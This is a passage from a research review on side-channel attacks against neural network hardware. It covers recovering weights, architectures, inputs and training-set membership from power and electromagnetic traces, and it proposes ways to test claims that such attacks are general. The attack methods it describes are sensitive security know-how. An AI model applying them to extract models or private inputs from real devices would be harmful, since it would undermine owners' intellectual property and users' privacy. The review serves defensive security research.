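In the last layer, each kernel produces the score for one class. If a kernel has the wrong sign, the copy almost always gets that class wrong, and the attacker can find and fix the error with a few labelled images. Before this correction, the copies made from 6,000 and 7,000 traces were less accurate than the one made from 5,000. In the middle of a network, the attacker can test a kernel's sign on the next layer, where the wrong choice gives much lower correlations.

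### Why random networks and random inputs mislead

Researchers who attack encryption usually test random keys and random messages, and many who attack neural networks now do the same. In BarraCUDA, for example, Horvath and colleagues gave their target network random weights and random inputs. This is reasonable for a cipher, whose real keys are random, but a trained network's weights are not random.

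Qaiss and colleagues filled their eight-layer architecture with two kinds of random weights and attacked each version with 10,000 noise-free traces. They drew the first set evenly from the range −5 to 5, as in BarraCUDA. Trained weights are usually much smaller. With weights this large, a sum of 288 products is typically about 49 times as large as its inputs, and from the fourth layer on the values overflowed the 16-bit format, which can't store anything above 65,504. The second set came from the default settings of PyTorch, a common software library, and with these the values shrank towards zero. In both cases the values in the deeper layers barely varied, and the attack got every weight wrong from the fourth or fifth layer on, whereas it got much further into the trained network.

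An attack's success or failure on a random network is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on a trained one. In this experiment, the random network's deep layers were harder to attack than a trained network's, but in the experiment with noise described below, random weights were associated with much better results in the first two layers.

The attack also made more errors with random pixels than with any of the several sets of photographs tested. This was true in nearly every layer, especially the deep ones. Photographs like those the network was trained on produce more varied values in its deeper layers. The attack worked less well with photographs that the network classified badly than with the others.

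The attacker therefore needs thousands of realistic inputs, which are easy to get for a camera that recognises everyday objects but harder to get for a medical scanner. The trick of setting three of every four inputs to zero can also conflict with this requirement, because it makes the image unrealistic.

### What happens to errors

Horváth and colleagues argued in their 2024 review that errors build up from layer to layer. In their example, a value in the second layer combines 27 results from the first. If each result has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the combined error has a standard deviation of √27 × σ, or about 5.2σ.

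To estimate how errors in recovered weights affect accuracy, researchers added Gaussian noise to the weights of trained networks and measured their accuracy. MobileNet, a small image network, stayed above 77.80% accuracy only if the correlation between its original and altered weights was higher than 0.9994. The best attacks at the time reached 0.9975, so the researchers concluded that attackers could not yet make a useful copy of MobileNet. Depth did not fully explain why some networks tolerated more noise than others. Among three versions of ResNet, the deeper ones were more sensitive to noise, but DenseNet-121 tolerated more noise than MobileNet despite having more than four times as many layers.

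By contrast, Qaiss and colleagues found that, at least without noise, their copies of the eight-layer network classified images as well as the original despite having many wrong weights. The two studies differ mainly in the size and origin of the errors. A correlation of 0.9994 corresponds to random errors of about 3.5% of the typical size of a weight. When rounding causes the attacker to choose a neighbouring weight, the error is at most 0.1% of that weight. If every weight were off by one such step, the correlation would still be above 0.999999.

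Small errors can also disappear during the computation. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight in a kernel by a single step and compared the running totals with the original ones. Within a few additions, rounding had made more than 80% of the totals identical again. ReLU removes an error whenever the correct and incorrect values are both negative. Convolutional layers and max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small region) made errors more common, while ReLU and batch normalisation made them rarer.

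Yoshida and colleagues could go back and correct an early mistake because it distorted the later integer sums. With rounding, an early mistake leaves little trace in later sums, so Qaiss and colleagues expect such backtracking to be ineffective.

Horváth and colleagues also did not include an attack in their simulation. They perturbed all the weights directly, so they could not measure what happens when a badly recovered layer gives the attacker the wrong inputs for the next one. Coqueret and colleagues measured this effect for their own attack, on a network with five layers of weights and 64-bit numbers. They compared the largest weight error in each layer with and without the errors carried over from earlier layers.

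| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier errors | 2⁻³⁸·¹ | 2⁻³³·⁸ | 2⁻²⁹·⁷ | 2⁻²⁶·⁶ | 2²·¹ |
| Without earlier errors | 2⁻³⁸·¹ | 2⁻⁴¹·⁹ | 2⁻⁴²·⁸ | 2⁻⁴¹·³ | 2²·⁰ |

The carried-over errors grew by a factor of 9 to 20 per layer but were still about one hundred-millionth in the fourth layer. The last layer has no ReLU, so it required a different method, and its largest error was about 4 in both cases. Even so, the copy matched the original on 97.2% of images.

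### Adding realistic noise

Functional copies seem much harder to recover once the traces contain noise. Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to their simulated traces of the eight-layer network. When the noise's standard deviation equaled the effect of four flipped bits, a functional copy took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With noise equal to eight flipped bits it took about 400,000, and with sixteen even 800,000 were not enough.

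To find out how much noise a real attack faces, the researchers used BarraCUDA, which three of them (Horvath, Batina and Yarom) had helped invent, as a reference. They simulated BarraCUDA's experiment with 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0, again with random weights and inputs. At each step, they gave the attacker the true values of all earlier weights and inputs, as in the original evaluation, so errors could not build up. With a noise level of 850, the simulated results were consistent with BarraCUDA's real ones.

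They then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0 with realistic images, keeping the noise and the number of traces the same. This time the attacker had to rely on the weights recovered so far. The table shows the share of weights that the attack recovered exactly.

| | Random network, earlier values given | Trained network, earlier values recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 85.76% | 33.9% |
| Second layer | 76.39% | 1.74% |

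The trained eight-layer network gave a similar figure for its first layer, 38.3%.

The comparison changes the weights, the inputs and the treatment of errors at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. Realistic images helped the attacker in the noise-free tests, so the drop probably comes from the trained weights and the build-up of errors.

The formula by Brier and colleagues from the first section gives a rough idea of why the attack fails. For a 16-bit value and a noise level of 850, the correlation for the correct weight is about 0.0024. With 12.24 million traces, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.0003, so the correct weight is easy to distinguish from unrelated candidates. A neighbouring weight whose predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with the correct ones is much harder to rule out. Its expected correlation with the traces is only about 0.00002 lower, and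 chance variation in that gap is almost twice as large.

These percentages count only exact weights, and a functional copy can tolerate many small errors. But even a functional copy would be far from feasible at this noise level, which is 53 times the level at which 800,000 traces were too few. The attacker would need more than 40 million traces if the number required grew only in proportion to the noise, and more than two billion if it grew with the square of the noise, as is usual for CPA.

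*BarraCUDA* predicts that the number of traces "should not increase" for deeper layers, because its attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. The simulation is strong evidence against that for trained networks. The noise level is less certain, because it was inferred from the attack's success rate rather than measured. It also applies to only one chip and one way of predicting that chip's signal. A better leakage model, such as the one in *Kraken*, reduces the activity that counts as noise.

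### The value of a partial copy

An attacker who recovers only the early layers can train the rest. Qaiss and colleagues kept the recovered layers, replaced the others with random weights, and trained the network on up to 50,000 labelled images. For all three architectures, the more layers the attack had recovered, the fewer images the network needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. The attacker can also tell where to stop, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others in the layer where extraction fails.

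Without noise and with the best choice of positions, the attack on ResNet-18 failed only in the second-to-last layer, so an attacker would have had most of the network to build on. At BarraCUDA's noise level, however, the attack did not fully recover even the first layer.

A partial copy can also help an attacker design adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a wrong answer, to use against the original model. These examples fooled the original more often when the copy contained more recovered layers. Examples designed on a functional copy of the whole eight-layer network worked about as well as those designed on an exact copy.

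In other cases, most of the model is already public. Many developers adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that an attacker then has to recover only the additional weights. This makes the task much smaller, provided the chip keeps them separate from the original weights. If the developer merges the two sets before installing the model, every weight in the adapted layers changes.

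### Integers and other number formats

The rounding problem depends on the number format, so it may be much smaller on other designs. Qaiss and colleagues suggest that models with integer weights could be easier to recover, but did not test any. A chip does not round the sum when it adds integers, so two neighbouring weights give different totals for every input except zero. In BarraCUDA, the 8-bit weights took fewer traces to recover than the 16-bit ones, but they were on a different chip.

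Integer networks still have the other problems. Their deeper layers discard differences between images, and ReLU produces zeros. An 8-bit format can also force the attacker to guess four weights together, as in the deeper layers in BarraCUDA.

Floating-point designs also differ. The simulation used 16-bit numbers for both the weights and the running totals. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues examined a language model on a desktop GPU and found that the chip multiplied 16-bit numbers but kept the totals in 32 bits. With the extra digits, neighbouring weights should give the same total much less often. But each stored total on that GPU depended on eight weights, which would be a different obstacle for the attacker.

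## Can an attack work without knowledge of the design?

An attack can work without a full description of the chip, but the attacker then needs other access or data. In the published examples, this is the ability to run other networks on the target, control over its inputs, a very large number of queries, or thousands of labelled traces from a similar device. Many of these attacks also recover much less than a full set of weights. Some papers call their attacks portable, platform-agnostic or implementation-agnostic, but few tested them on a second design, and none showed that a finished attack works unchanged on a new one.

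### Building templates on the target itself

Google has not published the Edge TPU's internal organisation, instructions or compiler details. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) nevertheless recovered the architectures of networks running on the chip. They ran their own networks on the target, recorded the electromagnetic signal of each as a template, and compared these templates with the trace of the unknown network. This attacker does not need to know why a layer produces a certain signal, as long as the chip produces a similar signal whenever it runs that layer.

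Earlier attacks on architectures relied on a library of templates or a classifier that the attacker prepared in advance. A template library quickly becomes too large, because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues recorded the same pooling layer in two networks, one with 8 kernels in its first layer and one with 32. The pooling layer's traces looked very different because it processed four times as much data in the second network.

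The researchers list 5,528 possible settings for a single layer. A library of all two-layer combinations would need 5,528² templates, or about 31 million, and every further layer would multiply that by 5,528. An attacker who builds the templates during the attack needs only 5,528 more for each layer. The attacker tries all candidates for the first layer, keeps the one with the highest correlation, and then tries all candidates for the second layer behind it, which takes 11,056 templates for the two layers.

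Kurian and colleagues tested the attack on 18 ready-made networks for the Edge TPU and recovered 99.91% of the settings on average. They recovered 14 of the networks without error. In MobileNet V2, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, finding 963 nodes in a fully connected layer that had 965.

This accuracy does not cover how the layers connect. All but one of the 18 networks have branches that split and later rejoin. The attack can recognise where two branches join, but the trace does not show which earlier layer the second branch comes from. For one type of join, the researchers could identify that layer by setting weights in the target network to zero, which a real attacker could rarely do. In the evaluation, they assumed that the attacker guesses the connections correctly.

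The attack also works only if its list of candidates includes the correct setting. The published list includes only kernels from 2×2 to 7×7, but MobileNet and ResNet-50 also use many 1×1 kernels, so the researchers presumably searched a longer list than they published. If the correct setting were missing, the attack would return the closest wrong one.

TPUXtract needs no second device if the target can run the attacker's networks in the same setup as the secret one. If a locked product does not allow this, the attacker needs another copy that does, and the differences between copies matter again. The attacker must also know the target's software environment, because the templates have to pass through the same software as the secret network.

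Kurian and colleagues first had to identify the TPU on its board, determine its clock frequency, find where its signal was strongest, and find a recurring pattern for aligning the traces. They did not need to work out how the chip orders its partial sums, because they did not try to recover any weights.

The attack takes about three hours per layer, nearly all of it spent producing templates. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 take three and a half days, and the 242 layers of EfficientDet-Lite0 take about a month. Kurian and colleagues argue that an attacker could adapt the method to other chips with minor adjustments. This is plausible, since the attacker would produce new templates for each chip, but Kurian and colleagues tested the method only on the Edge TPU.

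### Combining measurements that share a weight

On every chip, a convolutional layer multiplies each weight by many different inputs. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues used this property in two ways, one specific to GPUs and one they call platform-agnostic.

The GPU-specific model covers multiplications that happen at the same time. On the Jetson Orin Nano, one Tensor Core instruction combines the same weight with 16 different inputs, and each result overwrites an old sum in a register. The predicted signal is the total number of bits that flip:

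P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

where s is the old sum for one input, s′ is the new one and HD is the Hamming distance. If the attacker predicted only one of the 16 sums, the other 15 would count as noise. To write down this formula, the researchers had to find out which instruction TensorRT uses, how many weights enter each sum and which threads share a weight.

The platform-agnostic model combines readings from different moments in the same trace. Suppose a chip multiplies an unknown weight by 1 and later by 3, and the attacker is trying to tell whether the weight is 3 or 5. The first product is either 3 or 5, which both contain two 1 bits in binary. The second is either 9 or 15, which contain two and four 1 bits respectively, so one trace is enough to distinguish the candidates.

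The principle of combining predictions applies to any chip and can reduce the number of traces needed, but the attacker still has to know enough about the design to tell when the chip uses the weight and what signal to expect each time. In *Kraken*, those predictions came from the GPU-specific model. *Kraken* tested the combined attack only on the Jetson board, but tested the GPU-specific model on a second GPU as well.

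How many traces the attack saves is unclear. For the GPU-specific model, Horvath and colleagues give an average of 300,000 traces per weight in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. One weight took just over 10,000 traces with three moments combined, but they give no average for the combined attack.

*Kraken* contrasts these figures with the millions of traces in BarraCUDA. On the same type of board, however, BarraCUDA needed about 300,000 traces in one test and at most 3 million. *Kraken*'s improvement is clear if its correct average is 100,000 traces, but modest in some cases if it is 300,000. Its target was harder, though, with a clock almost 50% faster and much more parallel arithmetic.

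The attack also relied on chosen inputs. Each stored sum depended on four 8-bit weights, so the researchers set three of every four inputs to zero, as in BarraCUDA.

Horvath and colleagues also point out that the number format gives the attacker a clue before any measurement. Software that converts a network's weights to integers often scales each block of weights so that the largest one fills the available range. At least one weight in the block then has the largest or smallest possible value. The clue helps only a little, because the attacker does not know which weight it is.

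The second GPU was a desktop RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The attacker was given seven of the eight weights in each sum and had to recover only the last one, from 5,106 candidates. With 2 million traces of the GPU's emissions recorded from 100 cm away, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for a third. Random guessing would put it near rank 2,500 on average, so the signal depends on the weights even at that distance.

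A real attacker would not know the other seven weights. The attacker could keep their combined contribution constant and guess it along with the eighth weight, but that leaves about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion) combinations for every weight. A language model also takes its first-layer inputs from a fixed table, so the attacker cannot set them to convenient values. Horvath and colleagues describe the long-distance attack as a proof of concept with limited practical use.

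### Measuring only whether a neuron is active

An attacker can avoid predicting partial sums. The microcontroller attack described in the previous section uses the side channel only to tell whether a neuron is active, and calculates the weights from that. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) explains the method in detail. A ReLU neuron is active when its weighted sum is positive. The attack needs only the sign of the finished sum, so the order in which the chip adds the products does not matter.

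Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 8), and the attacker does not know the three numbers. With x₂ at 0, the neuron switches on when x₁ passes 4. With x₁ at 0, it switches on when x₂ passes 2. The sum is zero at each of these points, so

4w₁ + b = 0 and 2w₂ + b = 0

So w₂ is twice w₁, and b is −4 times w₁. If the attacker sets w₁ to 1, they get 1, 2 and −4 for w₁, w₂ and b, each half its true value. As described earlier, scaling by a positive factor does no harm.

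The attacker finds each switching point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the neuron is off at x₁ = 0 and on at x₁ = 10, the attacker tries 5, where it is on, and then 2.5, where it is off. After ten steps, the attacker knows the switching point to within about 0.01. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the attacker needs about 1,000 such points.

The software on the target board runs ReLU in the same time for every value, as a defence against timing attacks. It does this with a 32-bit mask that is all zeros if the neuron is inactive and all ones if it is active. The two masks differ in all 32 bits, and this difference affects the electromagnetic signal. A clustering algorithm can then sort the traces into two groups without labelled examples, so the attacker does not need a profiling device.

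At first, the attacker does not know which group is active. In a layer of 256 neurons, this would leave 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs. However, active neurons in the same layer leave similar traces, so the attacker can match the groups across neurons and narrow the whole layer to two possibilities. The attacker can then identify the wrong one because the equations for the next layer do not fit it.

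The attack still requires the exact architecture, a network that uses only ReLU, and unlimited queries with inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker must also be able to find each neuron's activation in the trace. However, the attack does not require the network's confidence scores, which earlier mathematical attacks often used.

The attack took about 67 million queries on the fully connected network, which has 1.7 million parameters, and about 460,000 on the small convolutional network, a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 parameters. If every query needs 13 traces for a reliable reading, as calculated in the previous section, the totals are about 870 million and 6 million traces.

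The queries alone would not have been enough. Coqueret and colleagues trained another copy of the MobileNet on just the same queries and the labels the target returned. It classified only 19.6% of real test images correctly, compared with 59.2% for the copy from the side-channel attack and 59.7% for the original. Most of the difference between the side-channel copy and the original came from the last layer, which has no ReLU. Giving that copy the true weights for the last layer raised its agreement with the original from 88.4% to 99.56%.

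The number format still limits the precision. In the second-to-last layer of the MobileNet, the largest weight error was about 0.05 with 32-bit numbers and about 0.00002 in a simulation with 64-bit numbers. Many accelerators take 8-bit inputs, which have only 256 levels, so an attacker could locate switching points only roughly. Coqueret and colleagues did not test 8-bit inputs.

The side-channel experiments also covered only one type of microcontroller. CMSIS-NN, a library for other ARM chips, uses a similar mask, so the method may work on those chips too. On a parallel accelerator, many neurons can go through ReLU in the same clock cycle, and the attacker would have to separate their signals first. Reading the state of a single neuron therefore depends on the design, even though the mathematics of the attack does not.

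### Recovering only the architecture

An attacker who wants only the architecture can use much coarser signals. Maia and colleagues measured the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable, and DeepTheft, by Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2024), uses power readings. Neither attack requires predicting partial sums. But according to Coqueret and colleagues, both learn from labelled traces, so the attacker needs an open device on which to record known networks.

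Kurian and colleagues list four Nvidia GPUs as targets of the magnetic attack. This suggests the procedure works on more than one GPU, but not that a classifier trained on one would work on another.

Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay describe their attack in *AI Attacks AI* as "portable to other hardware neural networks". They tested it on a single FPGA board running the smallest of the three configurations of NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source accelerator. They trained classifiers on power traces from variants of a four-layer network, then used them without retraining on LeNet, another small network.

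The classifiers identified LeNet's settings with accuracies ranging from 95% for the type of pooling to 100% for the kernel size. If the errors were independent, the classifiers would get all seven settings right for about 90% of traces. The trained attack did transfer across models, but the test covered only LeNet's first convolutional and first pooling layers.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the attack would also work on much larger networks, because these consist of the same building blocks. The recordings by Kurian and colleagues are evidence against this, because two identical pooling layers left different traces depending on the layers before them. A classifier trained on the early layers of small networks could therefore fail deeper in a large one.

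The claim of portability to other hardware has a similar problem. The tested version of NVDLA computes up to eight kernels at a time, so a layer with 20 kernels runs in three batches of 8, 8 and 4. On a chip that computes 16 at a time, the same layer would run in two batches. An attacker who still assumed batches of eight would conclude that the layer has between 9 and 16 kernels. The attacker could repeat the procedure on the new chip, but would have to train new classifiers.

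### Recovering the input or its class

An attacker who wants to know what a network is processing may not need the exact input. With a medical image, for example, it may be enough to learn which disease the image shows. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict an image's class from a single electromagnetic trace.

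The attack is called implementation-agnostic because the attacker does not have to know the hardware, the software or the network's weights. But the attacker needs a similar device running the same network, and has to feed it thousands of images whose classes are known. The table compares the attack's accuracy with that of the networks. Each set of images has ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

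| Device | Network | Images | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA board | Fully connected | Digits | 84.2% | 45.6% |
| FPGA board | LeNet-5 | Digits | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| FPGA board | Three-layer convolutional | Digits | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| FPGA board | ResNet-18 | Digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA board | Fully connected | Small photographs | 54.3% | 54.7% |
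| FPGA board | ResNet-18 | Small photographs | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA board | SqueezeNet | Larger photographs | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet-5 | Small photographs | 72.4% | 96.3% |

The attacker does not need to know the network, but the attack's success still depends heavily on which network it targets. For digits, the accuracy ranges from 45.6% to 92.8% on the same board.

The attack on the Raspberry Pi was surprisingly accurate. From a single noisy trace, it identified a photograph's class much more often than the network did from the photograph itself. This is possible in principle, because the trace depends on the whole image, not just on the network's answer. But the attacker's classifier had only about 9,000 traces to learn from. It may also have picked up a difference unrelated to the images, such as a gradual change in temperature if the researchers recorded each class's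 photographs together.

Liu and colleagues recorded new traces and trained a new classifier for each device, which took 2 to 30 hours of profiling per network and set of images. Their results show that the method transfers between two very different designs, an FPGA accelerator and an ordinary processor. They tested each classifier on traces from the same collection as its training data, so the accuracies do not show how well it would work on another copy of the device.

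Other attacks try to reconstruct the image itself. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues combined profiling with a neural network that generates images, and reconstructed images that several network architectures had processed on the Edge TPU.

*Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) describes an attack that began on a board made for side-channel research. The researchers then applied it to two commercial boards and to FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, so the method transferred across very different setups. But on the two commercial boards, they had the accelerator process the same image 3,000 times, whereas a private photograph may pass through a network only once.

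Knowledge of the design can also improve a reconstruction that would partly work without it. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* compares attackers with different abilities and finds that the ability to separate the power traces of the red, green and blue channels mattered most, making the images much sharper. To separate them, an attacker would normally have to know when the accelerator processes each colour.

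*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) extends input recovery to language models. The attack estimates the model's internal state from an electromagnetic trace, and a second model turns this estimate into text. It recovered the secret keyword in 88.7% of traces, and some errors were close to the original word, such as "influen" for "influenza". All the prompts were the same sentence with one word changed, which makes the task much easier than recovering an arbitrary message. The same internal state can mean different things in different models, so the attacker would probably have to prepare the attack again for another model.

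### Recognising training data

In membership inference, the attacker only wants to know whether a given example was in the network's training data. If a hospital trained a network on patients with a particular disease, just learning that a person's record was in the data could reveal their diagnosis. The attack is possible because networks tend to make more confident and more accurate predictions on examples they were trained on.

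*Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) demonstrates an attack that uses only power traces from the target to infer whether an example was in its training data. The attacker trains four stand-in networks with the target's architecture on similar data and runs them on a copy of the target device. The attacker knows which examples these networks were trained on, so a classifier can learn how traces for those examples differ from traces for others. It then classifies a trace from the real target. The attacker does not need the target's weights or outputs, but does need its architecture, an identical device and the example's true class.

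The researchers tested the attack on two microcontrollers with different instruction sets. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen training example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen new example, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for fully connected networks.

| Images | 32-bit ARM chip | 8-bit chip |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.619 | 0.619 |
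| Clothing | 0.680 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 0.907 | 0.893 |

The results are similar on the two chips, which is good evidence that the method transfers across designs. But Sanjaya and Mishra profiled each chip separately, and neither chip is an accelerator.

The highest value comes from a network that had largely memorised its training data. It classified 93.9% of its training images correctly but only 19.0% of new ones, so an attacker who could tell from the trace whether the network was right would have a strong clue about whether an image was in the training data. With only correctly classified images, the value on the ARM chip fell from 0.907 to 0.685.

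Better-trained networks were harder to attack. For digits, the value on the ARM chip fell to 0.568 when the researchers increased the training data from 2,000 images to 5,000. Even for the most vulnerable network, an attacker who wrongly flagged only 1% of new images would have detected about 20% of the training images.

Sanjaya and Mishra also tested whether attacks on the ARM chip transferred between image datasets without retraining. A classifier trained on networks for CIFAR-10 scored 0.860 on a network for CINIC-10, which contains similar photographs. That was almost as high as the score of the classifier trained for CINIC-10. Results were generally closer to guessing when the datasets had less in common. The transfer therefore depended on similar data, even though the chip and the network's architecture stayed the same.

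### Which claims show method transfer and which show trained-attack transfer?

The table lists the attacks for which the published experiments show what changed and what the attacker had to redo.

| Attack | What changed | What the attacker redid | What the experiment shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurian and colleagues | 18 networks on the Edge TPU | Templates for each layer | Method transfer across models |
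| Horvath and colleagues, GPU-specific model | Two GPUs | Code analysis and predictions | Method transfer across designs, but only exploratory on the second GPU |
| Horvath and colleagues, combined moments | Nothing, since they used one GPU and one network | Not applicable | No transfer |
| Coqueret and colleagues | Several networks on one type of microcontroller | All queries and calculations | Method transfer across models, assuming error-free readings |
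| Gupta and colleagues | A different small network on the same board | Nothing | Trained-attack transfer across models, for the first layers |
| Liu and colleagues | An FPGA accelerator and a processor | Traces and training | Method transfer across designs |
| Sanjaya and Mishra, two chips | Two microcontrollers | Traces and training | Method transfer across designs |
| Sanjaya and Mishra, two sets of images | Networks trained on similar photographs | Nothing | Trained-attack transfer across models |

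In both cases where a trained attack transferred, the chip and its software stayed the same. The two attacks that learn from labelled traces were the easiest to move to another design, because the attacker can record new traces instead of analysing the chip. But they recover only an image's class or whether an example was in the training data. *Kraken*, the only attack here that recovers weights from an accelerator, still required the researchers to analyse the GPU's code.

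## How should a claim that an attack is general be tested?

Researchers should test a claim of generality on chips, setups, networks and designs that they did not use while developing the attack. They should also judge generality by the number of designs they tried rather than the number of traces they recorded. Most published attacks were tested on only one or two designs, usually the same ones used to develop the attack.

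### Keeping test cases out of the preparation

Suppose researchers have 10,000 traces from each of five boards. To test transfer across units, they should train the classifier on all the traces from four boards and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until each board has been the test board once. A common way to test a classifier is instead to shuffle all the traces, train on 90% of them and test on the rest. The classifier would then train on about 9,000 traces from every board, so its score would measure how well it handles boards it was trained on.

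The same rule applies to choices researchers make by hand. In Meyers's experiments, one classifier did best on the second board with 30 features, but this was visible only in that board's results. A researcher who settles on 30 for that reason has used the second board for preparation and needs a third for the test. The rule also covers the choice of probe position, alignment method and leakage model.

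Each type of transfer needs its own test:

| Transfer | What the researchers set aside | What they keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Across units | All traces from at least one copy of the chip | Design, network and measuring equipment |
| Across setups | All traces from at least one board type or probe placement | Chip, software and network |
| Across models | All traces of at least one network and its close variants | Chip, software and setup |
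| Across designs | All traces, templates and code analysis for at least one combination of hardware and software | Network, if the new design can run it |

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure. This is hard when comparing two chips, because switching chips also means repositioning the probe. Researchers can separate the two effects by removing the probe from the first chip, putting it back and recording again.

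Averaging the four tests would be misleading. If an attack is right 98% of the time on a new unit, 90% with a new probe placement, 80% on a new network and 0% on a new design, the average is 67%, which isn't close to any of the four results.

When researchers test whether a trained attack transfers, they may not change anything after they see the new target. When they test whether the method transfers, they may prepare the attack again, but they should write down the procedure, the time limit and the definition of success beforehand. Otherwise they can keep developing the attack, changing the leakage model until something works, which doesn't test whether the method transfers.

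### What the attacker knew and spent

Horváth and colleagues write that researchers rarely question their assumptions about the attacker. The taxonomy by Horváth and colleagues, described earlier, can serve as a checklist for these assumptions. A test of generality should also state the software version, the number format, any signal that marks the start of a computation, and whether the attacker was given the earlier weights. Qaiss and colleagues point out that *Kraken* assumes the attacker knows them.

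Researchers should report all the preparation an attack took, including failed attempts. The international standard for side-channel tests of encryption devices, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), divides the resources needed for testing into expertise, time and equipment. Researchers could report an attack's requirements under the same headings, with separate figures for each design. Suppose a team spends 400 hours preparing an attack on its first chip, and the attack then runs for 24 hours. If the second chip takes another 20 hours of preparation, the method transfers with little extra work. If it takes 300, most of the work was specific to the first chip. Readers could not tell these cases apart if the paper reported only the 24 hours.

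### Realistic targets and measures of success

The target should be a trained network that processes realistic inputs, since random weights and inputs can make an attack look better or worse than it is. The attacker should also have to calculate each layer's inputs from the weights recovered so far, including any that are wrong. Qaiss and colleagues recommend that future studies attack whole models this way, including the deeper layers.

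In their 2024 review, Horváth and colleagues found that most attacks on weights had been demonstrated on a single 3×3 kernel, which has nine weights. Recovering all nine is weak evidence that an attack can recover a whole layer. Even if an attack finds each weight with 99% probability, independently of the others, its chance of recovering all 864 weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0 is 0.99⁸⁶⁴, or about 0.02%.

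A few errors may not matter to a thief, so researchers should report both exact and functional recovery:

- For exact recovery, they should give the share of weights recovered bit for bit in each layer.
- For functional recovery, they should give the copy's accuracy on the task and how often it agrees with the original.

Measuring the copied model's accuracy can't replace measuring how many weights the attack recovered exactly, or vice versa. In the simulated attack on VGG-11, the copy was as accurate as the original even though the attack exactly recovered few of the weights in one layer.

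Researchers should also say how the attack chooses between tied candidate weights. Qaiss and colleagues always took the numerically largest. Counting a tie as a success whenever it includes the correct weight would overstate what an attacker could recover.

### A baseline without traces

An attack on an architecture should do better than an attacker who has no traces and guesses from common designs. According to Horváth and colleagues, the kernels in the most common networks are 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7. If 60% of the layers in a test have 3×3 kernels, an attacker who always guesses 3×3 is right 60% of the time. An attack with 80% accuracy then removes only half of the baseline's errors:

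(80 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 0.5

Custom networks would also make a harder test than ready-made ones. An attacker who knew that the target was one of the 18 ready-made networks used by Kurian and colleagues would only have to identify it, and could then look up every setting.

One baseline for weight recovery is to download public weights for the same architecture, since many products may use them unchanged. Another is to train a stand-in network using the same number of queries as the attack, as Coqueret and colleagues did.

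A study of phone apps suggests that such baselines could be strong. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, collected about 210,000 Android apps and found 16,500 models in them, but only about 3,000 distinct ones. An existing tool could read about a third of the distinct models straight from the app files because those models were unprotected. These figures may not hold for cameras or cars, but they are a reason to test whether the attacker needed a probe at all.

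### Why detecting a leak is not enough

A leak found with Welch's t-test, introduced in the first section, does not by itself show that an attack works on a new design, because detecting a leak can take far fewer traces than exploiting it. In BarraCUDA, the published leakage test for one weight used 30,000 traces, while recovering weights took up to 20 million on one of the boards.

As the first section noted, a large t-value shows that a leak exists but not that an attacker can exploit it. For two groups of n traces with the same standard deviation, the formula simplifies to

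t = d·√(n/2)

where d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers often treat a t-value above 4.5 as a leak. A difference of 0.5 standard deviations reaches that value with about 160 traces per group, and a difference of 0.001 reaches it with about 40 million. With enough traces, even a tiny difference produces a large t. Schneider (2015), in *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, therefore lists as a drawback that the test gives no information about how hard an attack would be. Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, also warns that the test has limited quantitative meaning on its own.

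Even a large difference between traces may reveal little about the secret. Suppose a chip's signal depends only on the sign of a 16-bit weight. In a test, traces for the weight −3 would differ clearly from traces for random weights, because about half of the random weights are positive. An attacker who measures this signal learns only the sign, which leaves about 32,768 of the 65,536 candidates no matter how many traces are collected.

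The t-test can also miss a leak that an attacker could use. Suppose a chip leaks the Hamming weight of an eight-bit value, and the researcher compares the fixed value 15 with random values. The binary form of 15 is 00001111, which has four 1 bits, and random bytes also have four on average. The group averages are the same, so the t-test detects no difference, although correlation power analysis (CPA) on varying values would work well.

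### What ISO/IEC 17825 certifies

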